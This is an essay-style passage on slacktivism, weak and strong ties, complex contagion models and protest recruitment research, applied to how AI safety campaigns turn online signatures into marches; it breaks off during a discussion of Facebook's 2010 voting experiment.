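# Weak Ties, Slacktivism and AI Safety Campaigns: When Online Attention Leads to Offline Action

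## What slacktivism and weak ties mean, and the question for AI campaigns

AI safety campaigns are organised public efforts to slow, regulate or stop the development of advanced AI on grounds of safety. Their open statements collect tens of thousands of signatures, and sometimes far more, but a few hundred people is a good turnout for their marches. Critics of online activism call this "slacktivism", a disputed and mostly pejorative word for support that takes almost no effort and leads to nothing more demanding. They explain it using the sociological idea of a "weak tie", a link between acquaintances. Online campaigns spread from one acquaintance to another, and most people will pass on a link for an acquaintance, but few will give up a Saturday for one, let alone risk arrest.

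That account may be right for AI campaigns, but it combines several claims, some much better supported than others. It also grew out of arguments about the American civil rights movement and early Facebook.

### Weak ties and strong ties

The terms "strong tie" and "weak tie" come from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) defines the strength of a tie as a "probably linear" combination of the time two people spend on each other, the emotional intensity of the relation, their intimacy (confiding in each other), and the services they do for each other. The paper left the weights to later research and required only that most people could roughly agree whether a given tie was strong, weak or absent. A close friend, a sibling or an old comrade from a campaign is a strong tie, while a former colleague one meets twice a year is a weak one. Granovetter's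 main hypothesis was that the stronger the tie between two people, the larger the share of their contacts whom both of them know, which is why news tends to cross between groups over weak ties.

Two details usually drop out when writers carry the definition over to social media. Granovetter assumed that ties run both ways. And a footnote counts some relations as absent: nodding to a neighbour on the same street, say, or buying the morning paper from the same vendor. Knowing each other's names does not change this if the two hardly interact. By that standard a good part of what people call weak ties online are not ties at all. Someone who follows a campaign's account and has never exchanged a word with anyone in it stands to the campaign roughly as a reader stands to a newspaper. An old classmate who forwards the campaign's petition is a weak tie. So if a post reaches a million strangers and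 forty of them turn up, that is poor evidence about what acquaintances can get each other to do. (Granovetter did add that negligible ties might matter in some settings, such as disasters, and that the three categories were a convenience laid over a continuous scale.)

### From "slacker activism" to an accusation

"Slacktivism" began as a compliment, or at least a friendly joke. Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, found its earliest use in a 1995 seminar listing for the Cornerstone Festival, a Christian arts gathering in Illinois. Dwight Ozard and Fred Clark offered five lectures there under that title. According to Know Your Meme, the seminars were about the good that young people were doing at a time when adults thought them lazy. The examples were small and local, such as planting a tree.

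By 2001 the word had become negative, and newspapers were using it for chain emails. One was a petition against cuts to American public broadcasting. Two Colorado students had started it in 1995, and people were still forwarding it years later. In 2002 Barbara Mikkelson of the hoax-checking site Snopes described slacktivism as people's wish "to do something good without getting out of their chair". At this stage critics mostly complained that the emails clogged inboxes.

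Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, made it a political argument in 2009. He asked whether the publicity that causes gained from new media was worth the damage to older organisations if ordinary people drifted away from forms of activism that had been shown to work. His 2011 book *The Net Delusion* added examples, including a Facebook campaign to save the children of Africa. Times Higher Education's review of the book said the campaign was easy to join and did little beyond telling one's friends that one cared. Another example was an experiment by the Danish psychologist Anders Colding-Jørgensen, who set up a Facebook group falsely suggesting that Copenhagen was about to demolish a historic fountain. The group had 125 members within a day and eventually reached 27,500.

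Calling a campaign slacktivism can mean that clicking achieves nothing or that it takes the place of something better. The second accusation is more serious, since a merely useless click would do no harm. Schowalter's textbook definition in *Social Media Activism* includes it, describing a slacktivist campaign as one that asks for minimal effort, which substitutes for fuller action instead of adding to it. Christensen (2011) considered the two accusations separately in *Political activities on the Internet*, a review that could not establish a consistent effect of online campaigns on political decisions and found no evidence for substitution.

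It is better, then, to leave substitution out of the definition. Slacktivism here means low-effort support for a cause that is not followed by more demanding support, whatever the reason. Nobody can identify it at the moment of clicking, because someone who signs an online petition may later do more, such as join a local group. The neutral term for the click itself is a token act, meaning a show of support that takes almost no time, money or risk, such as a like, a share or an online signature. A demanding act, such as marching, organising, donating or quitting a job, takes much more of at least one of these. Where the line falls depends on who is acting. Carleton University's *‘Slacktivism’?* (2017) points out that marching is easier for people with free time and financial security, and under a repressive government even a "like" can be dangerous.

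### Gladwell's argument, premise by premise

The most quoted version of the case against online activism is an essay by the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, "Small Change", which the *New Yorker* published in October 2010. It opens with the four Black students who sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960. Weinberger (2011), in *Gladwell proves too much*, gives a fair outline of the reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

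1. Activism that challenges entrenched power is dangerous, and people find the courage for it through strong ties to others who are taking part. Two of the Greensboro four were roommates, and the group had talked the plan over for a month. Gladwell also leaned on research into the volunteers of Freedom Summer, the 1964 voter registration drive in Mississippi.
2. Social media platforms supply weak ties. These are good for spreading information, but they "seldom lead to high-risk activism". Online campaigns succeed when they ask little.
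3. Beating an organised establishment takes discipline and strategy, hence a hierarchy with someone in charge. Platforms produce networks, which have no centre and are prone to conflict and error.

Gladwell concluded that platforms make it easier for activists to express themselves and harder for the expression to have any effect.

The premises about ties concern who turns up, while the premise about hierarchy concerns what a movement can do once people have turned up. These are separate problems, so a campaign could have plenty of committed friends but no strategy, or a well-organized central office but no one to carry out its plans.

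Gladwell's premise about courage also applies only to dangerous activism, which most people who cite it seem to miss. A legal march through London or San Francisco carries almost none of the danger of a sit-in in the segregated South, so his argument gives no reason to expect AI marches to be small. It would apply to them only with a broader premise, that people need strong ties to make any sacrifice, even of an afternoon. That is plausible, but the civil rights cases cannot establish it.

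### The first replies

Objections came within days. In *What Gladwell Gets Wrong*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2010) disputed the contrast between weak and strong ties. She pointed out that ties vary continuously and change over time, and that as family and neighbourhood supply fewer close relationships, people will find their close friends among their looser contacts. A movement's strong ties would then come from a large pool of weak ones. In the discussion under the post, Tufekci also used Gladwell's opening example, the lunch-counter sit-ins, against his argument. On her reading of the sociologist Doug McAdam's research, the sit-ins were among the less dangerous tactics of the period. They spread through news and information networks, and the number of Black college students in a place predicted them better than the strength of ties did. The freedom rides, in which activists rode buses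 into the Deep South to challenge segregation, were far more dangerous and did need strong ties.

Common Dreams' *Is Social Networking Useless for Social Change?* (2010) argued that Gladwell had conflated strong ties with hierarchy. The Greensboro students had strong ties but no hierarchy, since nobody ordered them to sit in. Civil rights organisations had formally planned earlier sit-ins, and those had not spread. Martin Luther King could not command the local movements that invited him in, and local leaders could generally veto what they disagreed with. The reply also objected that comparing Twitter, a means of communication, with the NAACP, the oldest of the large civil rights organisations, is "like comparing a telephone to a PTA". The useful question is what an organisation can do with a tool like Twitter. Samuel, in *Strengthening weak ties online*, asked a version of this at the time,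 namely how online tools could deepen the relations between participants as well as activate them.

Gladwell responded to the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt in about 200 words, arguing that people had brought down governments before Facebook existed and that the protesters' use of new media was surely the least interesting fact about them. Weinberger seems right to object that, although earlier revolutions show that no particular medium is necessary, a medium may still influence when a revolt happens, who joins it or whether it wins.

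These replies are essays based on well-chosen cases, as Gladwell's was, and none of them counts how many online supporters of any cause went on to do more. They do show that his argument contains separate claims, so one can accept that dangerous activism calls for close friends while rejecting the claim that movements need a chain of command.

### Five places where a campaign can fail

For an online campaign to change anything by the route its organisers usually have in mind, five things have to happen.

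1. Reach: the message gets to people who had not heard of the cause or had not thought about it.
2. Token act: some of them like, share or sign.
3. Costly act: some of those march, donate, organise or resign.
4. Staying: they come back after the first time.
5. Effect on the target: a company or a government does something it would not otherwise have done.

A campaign can do well at one step and fail at the next. In 2024, tens of millions of accounts shared an AI-generated image with the words "All eyes on Rafah", about Israel's assault on the city in Gaza. The Week's *Does 'slacktivism' work?* reports that pro-Palestinian activists were frustrated that the image included no donation link or hint of how to help. Sharing it was a token act, and the image asked for nothing more demanding. Occupy Wall Street, which the same article discusses, failed to keep people involved. The movement sprang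 up almost overnight and people camped in the cold, but then it fizzled.

Campaigns can also skip steps. Schowalter describes how the comedian Jon Stewart gave a whole episode of *The Daily Show* to a stalled bill on health care for September 11 first responders and urged people to phone Congress, which then passed it. If the target is already close to conceding, acts that take minutes, such as phone calls, may be enough, and we could infer little about the campaign's chances from how few supporters marched.

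The slacktivism charge is about whether people move from token acts to more demanding ones. The conversion rate measures this as the share of people who, after doing one act for a campaign, go on to do a specific, more demanding one. If 1,000 people sign a petition and 20 of them later attend a march, the conversion rate from signing to marching is 2%.

One of Gladwell's own examples shows how easily the number can be misread. Friends of a Silicon Valley entrepreneur with leukaemia ran an online drive for South Asian bone marrow donors, which added about 24,000 people to the registry. Gladwell took it as proof that online campaigns work by not asking too much. But several hundred of those recruits went on to donate marrow, which can involve a general anaesthetic and a needle into the pelvis. That is a few per cent at most, but a registry only contacts people who match a patient, so most of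 the recruits were never asked to donate.

AI marches have the same denominator problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people sign a statement and 200 people march in London, a crude conversion rate of 0.2%. Suppose also that only 2,000 of the signatories live within reach of London, and that 100 of the marchers had signed, while the rest came with friends. Then 5% of the signatories who could have come did, twenty-five times the crude rate. Comparing signatures with turnout is therefore not enough to work out how many signatories were slacktivists.

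### The campaigns

Five groups appear often in the record of AI safety campaigning, and they want rather different things. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organised the best-known open statements. In its 2023 letter, it asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. In its 2025 statement, it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. PauseAI, which has national branches, wants governments to agree on an international pause and organises volunteers to write, lobby and demonstrate for one. ControlAI, based in London, also seeks a ban on superintelligence and mainly lobbies legislators. Stop the AI Race asks the heads of the leading laboratories to commit publicly to pausing if the others do. Pull the Plug, a British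 protest group, campaigns on a wider set of grievances about AI and wants the public to have a say in how it develops.

According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, people worried about advanced AI long preferred an "inside game" of jobs in laboratories, ministries and think tanks, and street protest took hold only in the couple of years before the article appeared in late 2025. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, attributes the small crowds to a dislike of protest, saying in the article that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, stronger ties among such people might not help much.

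"AI-mediated" campaigning can mean campaigns about AI, like the five above, or campaigns on any subject that use AI to write or send their messages. A PauseAI supporter who has a chatbot draft a letter to a member of parliament is doing both. The second sense complicates the terms in this section a little, because writing an individual letter used to take a modest effort, about an hour, and a language model can make it as easy as signing a petition.

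The whole comparison may also fail because slacktivism is a theory about recruiting volunteers, whereas AI safety campaigns try to change the conduct of developers whom firms pay and direct.

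## How attention spreads and why costly action spreads differently

Gladwell's claim that weak ties spread information well is the least disputed part of his argument. It comes from Granovetter, who reached it by thinking about groups of three people.

### Why news travels along weak ties

Suppose Anna is close friends with both Ben and Carla. Granovetter argued that Ben and Carla will then almost always have at least a weak tie to each other. Anna spends a lot of time with each of them, so they will eventually meet. Close friends also tend to be similar, and two people who both resemble Anna will probably get on. If they didn't, Carla would have the discomfort of disliking a close friend's close friend. Granovetter called the case where Anna has strong ties to both but they have no tie to each other the "forbidden triad", though it does sometimes occur. The sociologist James Davis analysed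 651 charts of friendship choices and found that in 90% of them such triads were rarer than chance would predict.

Granovetter assumed, as a deliberate exaggeration, that the forbidden triad never occurs. He defined a bridge as a tie that provides the only path between two people, and so between everyone on one side and everyone on the other. If Anna is close to both Ben and Carla, then under his assumption Ben and Carla know each other. Anna can also reach Ben through Carla, so her tie to Ben is not a bridge. A strong tie could be a bridge only if neither person had any other close friend, which is rare, so bridges are nearly always weak ties. Many weak ties are not bridges, though, because acquaintances often have friends in common. In a large network hardly any tie is the only path between two people, so Granovetter extended the argument to "local bridges", ties between people who would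 otherwise be at least three steps apart.

If someone tells a rumour to all their close friends, who tell all of theirs, many people hear it two or three times, because close friends share friends. If people are also a little less keen to repeat it at each round, the rumour dies inside a few cliques. Acquaintances share fewer friends, so a rumour passed between them reaches fewer people who have already heard it. Granovetter noted that without the loss of enthusiasm, everybody would eventually hear the rumour by either route. The advantage of weak ties is that more people hear it within a given time.

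Granovetter's 1973 paper offers little evidence, and Watts's *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science* describes it as almost entirely qualitative. Its best figures come from a Michigan junior high school where 851 pupils each ranked eight best friends. Starting from small random samples, the researchers reached the fewest pupils by following first and second choices and the most by following seventh and eighth. In another study, people tried to pass a booklet to a distant stranger through a chain of personal contacts. When a white sender passed it to a Black recipient, half the chains reached their target if the sender called the recipient an acquaintance, and 26% did if the sender called them a friend. Granovetter also interviewed 54 professionals who had found a job through a contact, and only 16.7% had been seeing that contact at least twice a week. These studies all concern access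 to people or information, and none required participants to do anything costly.

### The neighbourhood that could not organise

Granovetter applied the idea to costly collective action in a part of the paper that writers on slacktivism rarely mention. The Italian community of Boston's West End failed even to form an organisation against the urban renewal plan that later destroyed it. This was puzzling because the sociologist Herbert Gans, who had studied the neighbourhood from inside, described it as cohesive.

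Granovetter's explanation was that the West End was cohesive within small groups but not as a whole. People spent several evenings a week with the same relatives and friends. Hardly anyone belonged to a formal organisation, and few worked in the area. They met new people mostly through existing friends, so even their weak ties did not connect separate groups. Charlestown, another working-class district, successfully organised against the same city's renewal plan. It had many active organisations and most of its men worked locally, so residents had several separate ways to get to know each other.

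The West End had ways to spread information. As Granovetter pointed out, leaflets or radio announcements can tell everyone in a fragmented community that somebody is starting an organisation. But people rarely act on what they learn from mass media unless they also hear it from someone they know. They also want a reason to trust the leader, and a mutual acquaintance can vouch for the leader or intercede for them if something goes wrong. Without such chains of acquaintance, enthusiasm has to develop separately in each clique.

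Gladwell looked to close friends for commitment, which is hard to square with Granovetter's explanation that West End residents had many close friends but could not act together because they had too few acquaintances. The case suggests that a movement made up only of strong ties would be a set of separate cliques. It does not refute Gladwell's point about danger, since opposing a planning decision in Boston was not dangerous. Granovetter admitted that his explanation was speculative, because nobody had collected network data on either district. The bridging ties he had in mind also came from workplaces and clubs, where people meet repeatedly, so they were quite different from following an account online.

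### When one contact is not enough

Granovetter claimed that "whatever is to be diffused" would reach more people through weak ties. The sociologists Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, thought this far too general. One contact is enough to pass on a disease or a football score, but people may want to see several of their contacts do something first if it is costly, risky or controversial. Centola and Macy called such behaviour a complex contagion, and news or disease a simple one.

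The number of different sources matters more than the number of messages. Three friends who each mention a march once count as three sources, while one friend who posts about it ten times counts as one. Centola and Macy gave four reasons why people might wait for more than one source before acting. A joint effort is often not worth joining until enough others have joined. A surprising claim is more credible from two people than from one. Friends who take part make the activity look respectable, and excitement builds in a gathering. All four reasons fit a protest about AI fairly well, especially credibility, because people may dismiss a single acquaintance who thinks AI might kill everyone as eccentric.

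The difference this makes is easiest to see in a ring of 100 people, numbered in order, each of whom knows the two nearest people on either side. Persons 1 and 2 are going to a march, and everyone else will go only if at least two of their contacts are going. Person 3 knows both 1 and 2, so 3 joins. Person 4 now knows 2 and 3, so 4 joins, and so on. The same happens in the other direction, starting with person 100. Two people join in every round, and after 49 rounds all 100 are going.

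We can now add one long tie, between person 1 and person 50 on the far side. ("Long" describes how far apart two people would otherwise be in the network. Long ties are usually weak, but Centola and Macy distinguished length from weakness.) If one contact were enough, as with news, the spread would take 25 rounds without the long tie and 13 with it, because person 50 hears at once and starts a second wave. With a threshold of two, person 50 doesn't act at first, because only one contact is going. A second contact joins only after the wave has come almost all the way round, so the long tie saves just one round out of 49.

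A shortcut needs three ties to carry the behaviour across the circle. Two convince the first person on the far side, and the third gives that person's neighbour a second source. Centola and Macy called the number of ties in a bridge its width. For a threshold of *a* on the circle, the necessary width is *a*(*a* + 1)/2, so a threshold of three needs six ties and a threshold of four needs ten. Wide bridges form routinely among close friends who know each other's friends, but almost never among acquaintances scattered at random.

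Long ties can also do harm if they replace short ones, as when someone spends less time with neighbours and more with distant contacts. On this ring, with a threshold of two, removing a single local tie leaves a gap that the behaviour cannot cross. In real networks a behaviour can go round a gap, so Centola and Macy also simulated a grid of 40,000 people with eight contacts each. With a threshold of two, replacing a modest share of the ties with random ones sped up the spread, but once about a tenth were random, nearly every cascade failed at the start. With a threshold of three, that happened once about 3% were random.

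So a moderate number of weak ties can help even a complex contagion spread, provided people do not need much convincing. When their paper came out, Centola and Macy said they knew of no study that had directly tested whether real behaviour needs wide bridges. The closest research was on LiveJournal, a blogging site whose users were more likely to join a community if their friends in it were also friends with one another.

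### Two tests on real people

Centola then ran the missing experiment in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010). He recruited 1,528 people from health websites, who created anonymous profiles and were each given a handful of "health buddies." They could not talk to their buddies, but they received an email whenever one registered for a new health forum. Nobody outside the study knew the forum existed, so these emails were the only encouragement anyone got.

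Centola randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered kind, a person's buddies were often each other's buddies too. In the other kind, he shuffled the ties to remove this overlap. Everyone in a pair of networks had the same number of buddies, either six or eight. He ran six pairs for three weeks each, with 98 to 144 people per network, starting each time from one randomly chosen person. On average, 53.77% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.26% in the shuffled ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second email made people significantly more likely to register than one alone, and a third increased the likelihood by a smaller amount.

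People who registered after more emails were also more likely to return to the forum. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email ever returned, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. This is relevant to keeping supporters, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between networks. The emails stopped once someone registered, so people in the one-email group had all signed up at the first prompt and may simply be more impulsive.

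The buddies in Centola's experiment were anonymous strangers, with no affection or loyalty to influence them. The behaviour spread because their contacts overlapped. Strong ties usually come with such overlap, so its effect is easily mistaken for the effect of closeness. Centola expected costly behaviour to depend on clustering even more, which is reasonable, but his experiment could not show this because registering for a website takes almost no effort.

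In March 2013 the Human Rights Campaign, an American gay rights organisation, asked its Facebook followers to change their profile pictures to an equals sign while the Supreme Court considered same-sex marriage. About 3 million users did so within a week. State and Adamic, who worked at Facebook, could see who had changed their picture before whom (*The Diffusion of Support in an Online Social Movement*, 2015). The median woman who adopted the sign had already seen it on eight friends' profiles, and the median man on ten. After allowing for age, politics, religion and picture-changing habits, they estimated that the first friend multiplied the odds of adopting by 2.24 and the second by a further 1.64. The effect of each further friend shrank until about the sixth, after which the effect was flat.

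Those medians overstate how much convincing people needed, because a user who looked at Facebook every other day may have seen eight equals signs at once during a week when many people were changing their pictures. Observational data also can't fully separate influence from similarity. Friends of adopters tend to share the adopters' politics, and 12.5% of exposed users who called themselves very liberal adopted the sign, compared with 0.8% of conservatives. Facebook's analysts had the same problem when they mapped adoption. Michigan Public's *Facebook digs deeper into the adoption of equal sign profile pictures* (2013) reports that within cities such as Chicago and New York, areas of high adoption lay next to areas of low adoption. The analysts thought this could reflect differences in support for gay marriage or a lack of connections between the areas, and was probably due to both.

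Changing a profile picture is a token act, yet it seems to have spread partly as a complex contagion. It took little effort, but people's relatives and colleagues could see the new picture, and some of them would disagree with it. Whether an act is token or demanding therefore doesn't determine whether it spreads as a simple or a complex contagion. For example, a private signature and a public declaration may both take ten seconds and still spread differently.

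### The case for long ties

The strict threshold in Centola and Macy's model is hard to believe if taken literally. Some people will go to a march because one friend is going, and a few will go alone. In the Facebook data, 58,111 people displayed the equals sign before any of their friends did. This raises the question of whether the model's results hold when a few people act below the threshold.

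It matters a great deal, according to *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024). Eckles and colleagues started from the same ring, with a threshold of two. They kept everyone's ties to their immediate neighbours but replaced the ties to people two places away with long ties to random people. If people adopt only when at least two of their contacts have, the behaviour no longer spreads through the whole network, as Centola and Macy would predict. Eckles and colleagues then let a person with only one adopting contact adopt with a small probability *q* in each round.

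The spread now has two stages. At first the behaviour spreads slowly along the ring, because people occasionally adopt it after only one neighbour has. This forms an unbroken block of adopters, each with a couple of long ties to random places. Once the block is long enough, two of those ties are likely to reach the same distant person, just as two people in a modest crowd are likely to share a birthday. That person now has two adopting contacts, so they join and can start a new block. In a population of *n* people, the block needs to be only slightly longer than the square root of *n*, or somewhat over 1,000 people in a million.

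Spreading between neighbours is slow, but in a large population the jumps along long ties more than make up for it. The behaviour needs at least about *n*/4 rounds on the original ring, and at most about 4√*n*/*q* with the long ties, multiplied by a term that grows extremely slowly with *n*. Long ties therefore make the spread faster if *q* is well above 1/√*n*, a value that falls as the population grows.

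Simulations on real networks gave similar results. Eckles and colleagues used friendship and household networks from villages in China, India and Uganda, and Facebook friendships at 40 American colleges. In the simulations, people were certain to adopt a behavior once two of their contacts had, and had a 5% chance of adopting it if only one had. Randomly rewiring a tenth of the ties shortened the time to reach 90% of people in every set of networks. Adding random ties also sped up the spread more than adding ties between people who already had friends in common. In the Chinese villages, this was true even when 10% more random ties were compared with 25% more ties between people with mutual friends.

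Centola and Macy also tested a version of their model with noise and still found that long ties hindered spread, so noise alone does not explain the disagreement. The models also differ in what happens after someone adopts. In Centola and Macy's noisy version, people reconsidered in every round, so someone who had joined after a single contact was likely to drop out before anyone else followed. In the model of Eckles and colleagues, people who join almost always stay joined, and the researchers say their result depends on this. If adopters drop out too often, the block of adopters never grows long enough to spread across long ties. The disagreement therefore rests on two assumptions, that people sometimes act after a single contact and that they rarely reverse that decision.

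Different parts of a campaign therefore seem to fall under different models. A signature or one-off donation still counts if the person does nothing more. People who attend monthly meetings have to decide each time whether to go, which gives them many chances to drop out and is closer to Centola and Macy's case. A first march falls somewhere in between, because it can't be undone, but someone who never comes again won't be there to bring anyone else.

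The newer result also calls for caution because Eckles and colleagues counted every contact equally, whether a neighbour or a stranger across the country. Centola and Macy tried giving long ties half the weight of short ones, reasoning that an acquaintance persuades less than a friend does, and found that even behaviour with the lowest threshold then began to spread like a complex contagion. An acquaintance may have less than half a friend's influence when asking someone to spend a Saturday on the street.

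### What the periphery does, and how fast attention goes

Weakly involved people are very good at spreading a message. In *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests*, Barberá and colleagues (2015) studied Twitter activity around protests including those of the Occupy movement and the 2013 Gezi Park demonstrations in Istanbul. Location data from the Gezi messages showed that many of the most active users were at the protests. A much larger number of people each posted very little, but together they may have contributed as much as the most active users to how many people saw the protesters' messages. The researchers did not find the same pattern in Twitter data on other subjects.

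Gezi was a favourable case, because the mainstream Turkish media were vulnerable to censorship and online networks filled the gap, making the protests international news within hours. Barberá and colleagues warned that other protests might have too small a periphery to raise awareness as much. They also measured the audience for messages, not attendance. Still, their result is good evidence that supporters who only share things are useful. They do little for turnout directly, but the committed minority would have had a far smaller audience without them.

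That audience does not last. Petitions on the British government's website are good evidence of this because the site records every signature. *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2013) used a program that checked the site every hour for 18 months from August 2011, tracking 19,789 petitions with a total of 7.3 million signatures. Half the petitions had one signature, presumably the creator's. Only 0.7% reached the 10,000 signatures needed for an official response, and 0.1% reached the 100,000 needed for a debate in parliament.

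Yasseri and colleagues fitted a simple model of growth, in which the number of signatures *N* changes each hour according to

*N*(*t* + 1) = *N*(*t*) × (1 + *μ* × *r*(*t*)).

Here *μ* is the petition's appeal, and *r*(*t*) is an "outreach factor", the same for every petition on the site, that measures how well existing signatures bring in new ones *t* hours after launch. The outreach factor fell to 0.1% within ten hours, and a petition's outcome was more or less settled after a day. Petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours.

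The shape of the growth curve matters more for the theory than its speed. If signing were a complex contagion, growth would start slowly, while people waited for others, and take off once enough had signed. Even with hourly data, the researchers saw no slow start in the petitions that succeeded. They concluded that signing takes so little effort that many people are ready to do it without encouragement, so the organiser's problem is to reach them quickly. About half the site's visitors arrived from Facebook or Twitter, where people who miss a link on the first day usually never see it. The lack of a slow start is what a simple contagion would produce, and it fits the idea that weak ties are enough for private signatures.

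The ten-hour figure needs some care because it is an average over all petitions, most of which attracted little support, and a campaign with a mailing list can send out a second appeal. *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013) found that petitions on the government's previous site kept gaining signatures for a median of 27 days and a mean of 57, though usually slowly after the early burst. Success also became less rare. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) reports that 486 of the 10,950 petitions accepted during the 2015–2017 parliament, or about 4%, reached 10,000 signatures, and 65 reached 100,000. It also found signs that signing slowed once a petition had passed an official threshold, perhaps because people thought it had already succeeded.

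### What to expect of an AI safety campaign

These results give fairly definite expectations for an open statement about superintelligence. It should collect most of its signatures in a few early bursts, each following a news story or a post by someone with a large audience. The signatories should be widely scattered, and many of them should know nobody else who signed. Easy acts with no social risk normally spread this way, so this pattern would not be a sign of failure. Signing under one's own name in a field where colleagues disapprove carries social risk, so it should spread more like the equals sign on Facebook.

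The number of signatures in a place should be a poor guide to how many people there will march, and the number of supporters who know several other supporters should be a much better one. Suppose one city has 500 signatories who have never met, and another has 50 who share a university department, two group houses and a weekly meeting. Under the theory, the second city should do better at filling a coach to a march, and much better at filling it again the following year. Supporters who know each other need not live nearby. *Complex contagions* (2022) points out that wide bridges can form on Facebook across long distances, so a busy group chat whose members all know one another could partly substitute for a neighbourhood, though a list of subscribers who hear only from the organisers could not.

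Finding such clusters would not by itself prove the theory. People who worry about advanced AI are probably concentrated in a few places, such as San Francisco and London, because the companies and research groups are there. Their marches would be clustered even if nobody influenced anybody. Facebook's analysts could not fully explain their maps of equals signs for the same reason. A better test would compare signatories in the same city with similar views, to see whether those with two or three friends in the campaign turn up more often than those with none. Research on protest participants tries to make this kind of comparison.

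The two models of contagion make different predictions about a lone supporter, someone in a city with no local group who has seen one post and agrees with it. Under a strict threshold, that person will not act, so organisers would do best to ignore them and build up existing groups. If Eckles and colleagues are right, a few such people will act anyway, and any who keep going can start a new group. A campaign could find out which model is closer to the truth by asking whether its local branches began with several people who already knew existing members or with a single stranger who found the campaign online and stayed.

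## Who turns up in person, and who keeps coming

Most research on how people come to protest begins by surveying activists, most of whom knew someone in the movement before they joined. This is weak evidence that personal ties draw people in, because many people who stayed home may also have known someone. A useful study compares people who joined with people who stayed home, ideally all with a similar earlier interest in the cause.

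### The volunteers who went to Mississippi

Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that Gladwell relied on, allows such a comparison. Civil rights organisations recruited students, most of them white and from northern universities, to register Black voters in Mississippi and teach in "freedom schools". The work was dangerous. In June, while many volunteers were still in training, Klansmen murdered three campaign workers.

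Every applicant had filled in a long form, and the sociologist Doug McAdam later tracked the forms down. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), he compared 720 applicants who went to Mississippi with 241 "no-shows" who were accepted but withdrew. The applicants had filled in the forms before the summer, so their memories of it could not have affected their answers.

McAdam wrote in his 1988 book that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" to the project than the no-shows (quoted by the blogger Milan, 2017, in *Activism and social linkages*). But the people who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had stronger and more numerous ties to others who were going. McAdam argued that belief makes people willing to act, while their past involvement and their friends make them follow through. Someone who had second thoughts in June could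 withdraw quietly if they had applied alone, but would have to explain themselves if their room-mate was going to Mississippi.

Conviction still matters, since belief in civil rights must have made a large difference to which American students applied. But McAdam's result covers only those who had applied. They were all committed enough to volunteer for a summer in a hostile state, and a trait that everyone shares can't explain why some went and others didn't.

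About 75% of applicants to Freedom Summer went, a far higher rate than any petition achieves. The application was demanding, so it had put off most people who were only mildly interested. The rate would be much lower if we started counting from everyone who had agreed with a speech about the project, which weakens the contrast critics draw between the solidity of older movements and the dropout between signing and marching.

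The measure of friendship also has a problem. Two friends who applied and decided together each count as having a tie to a participant if they went, but not if they stayed at home, although they were just as close. So some of the difference may come from whatever swayed both friends, perhaps a frightening news report or a persuasive professor, rather than from the influence of a friend who had already decided. McAdam's other two factors also overlap with friendship, since people make activist friends by joining organisations and doing activism.

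McAdam meant his model for demanding or risky activism, which he distinguished from easier kinds. Evidence suggests that personal contact also helps bring people to ordinary demonstrations. Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The missing link in the diffusion of protest*, used data on more than 7,000 participants in 48 European demonstrations. They argue that seeing others take part matters less than an explicit request, which people often grant because they value their relationship with the person asking. *How strong are strong ties?* (2009) studied people who had been invited to protest. Among the better-off, an invitation from someone close was about twice as likely to succeed as one from an acquaintance or a stranger. Among poorer people, closeness made no difference. The paper's explanation is that a friend can make someone want to go, but that is not enough for a person without the means.

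### Friends who keep people at home

McAdam became dissatisfied with the lesson people drew from Freedom Summer, which looks like good evidence for the importance of strong ties. He and Ronnelle Paulsen returned to the same applicants in *Specifying the Relationship between Social Ties and Activism* (1993), and in *Beyond Structural Analysis* (2001) McAdam set out what he thought was wrong with the usual account.

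Ties to people already in a movement can't explain how the movement starts, because at that point nobody is in it. A more practical problem is that everybody has many ties, and these often conflict. A student may have a friend who is going to Mississippi and a mother who is terrified of the trip. Researchers who count only the friend will miss why the student stayed home. Even when a tie does bring someone in, knowing that it exists doesn't explain how it did so. McAdam quotes the sociologist Roger Gould, who compared finding such ties to noticing that people with plague have been in contact with other people with plague.

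McAdam and Paulsen proposed that a person joins when four conditions hold:

1. Somebody actually asks them.
2. They come to see taking part as something that a person like them does (a good Christian, say, or a serious socialist).
3. The people who normally support them in that identity agree.
4. Nobody who matters to another part of their life strongly objects.

A single close friend can handle the first three, which is why strong ties are so effective when they work. Strong ties do harm with the fourth. Suppose an old university friend asks a software engineer to join a march against the engineer's own company. The friend can argue that careful engineers ought to be alarmed, and the engineer may agree. But if her husband and closest friends all work there too, most of her strong ties give her reasons to stay at home.

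On this view, the number of close friends a supporter has is much less informative than which of the supporter's identities those friends support. It also suggests that a weak tie could sometimes have more influence than a strong one. An acquaintance whom the engineer admires professionally may be better placed to tell her what careful engineers do than a cousin who has never written code. McAdam and Paulsen's evidence comes from one unusual campaign, though, and the model is so flexible that it would be hard to disprove. If somebody with activist friends stays at home, we can always suppose that some other tie was stronger.

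### Clicks and votes on Facebook

On 2 November 2010, the day of the American congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message at the top of the page encouraging them to vote. It included a link to a list of polling places, an "I Voted" button, and the profile pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed the button. Around 611,000 randomly chosen users got the same message without the pictures, and around 613,000 got no message. For *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted, so they didn't have to rely on users' own reports.

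The message showing friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. An otherwise identical message without the faces had no measurable effect, so the faces seem to have caused the increase.

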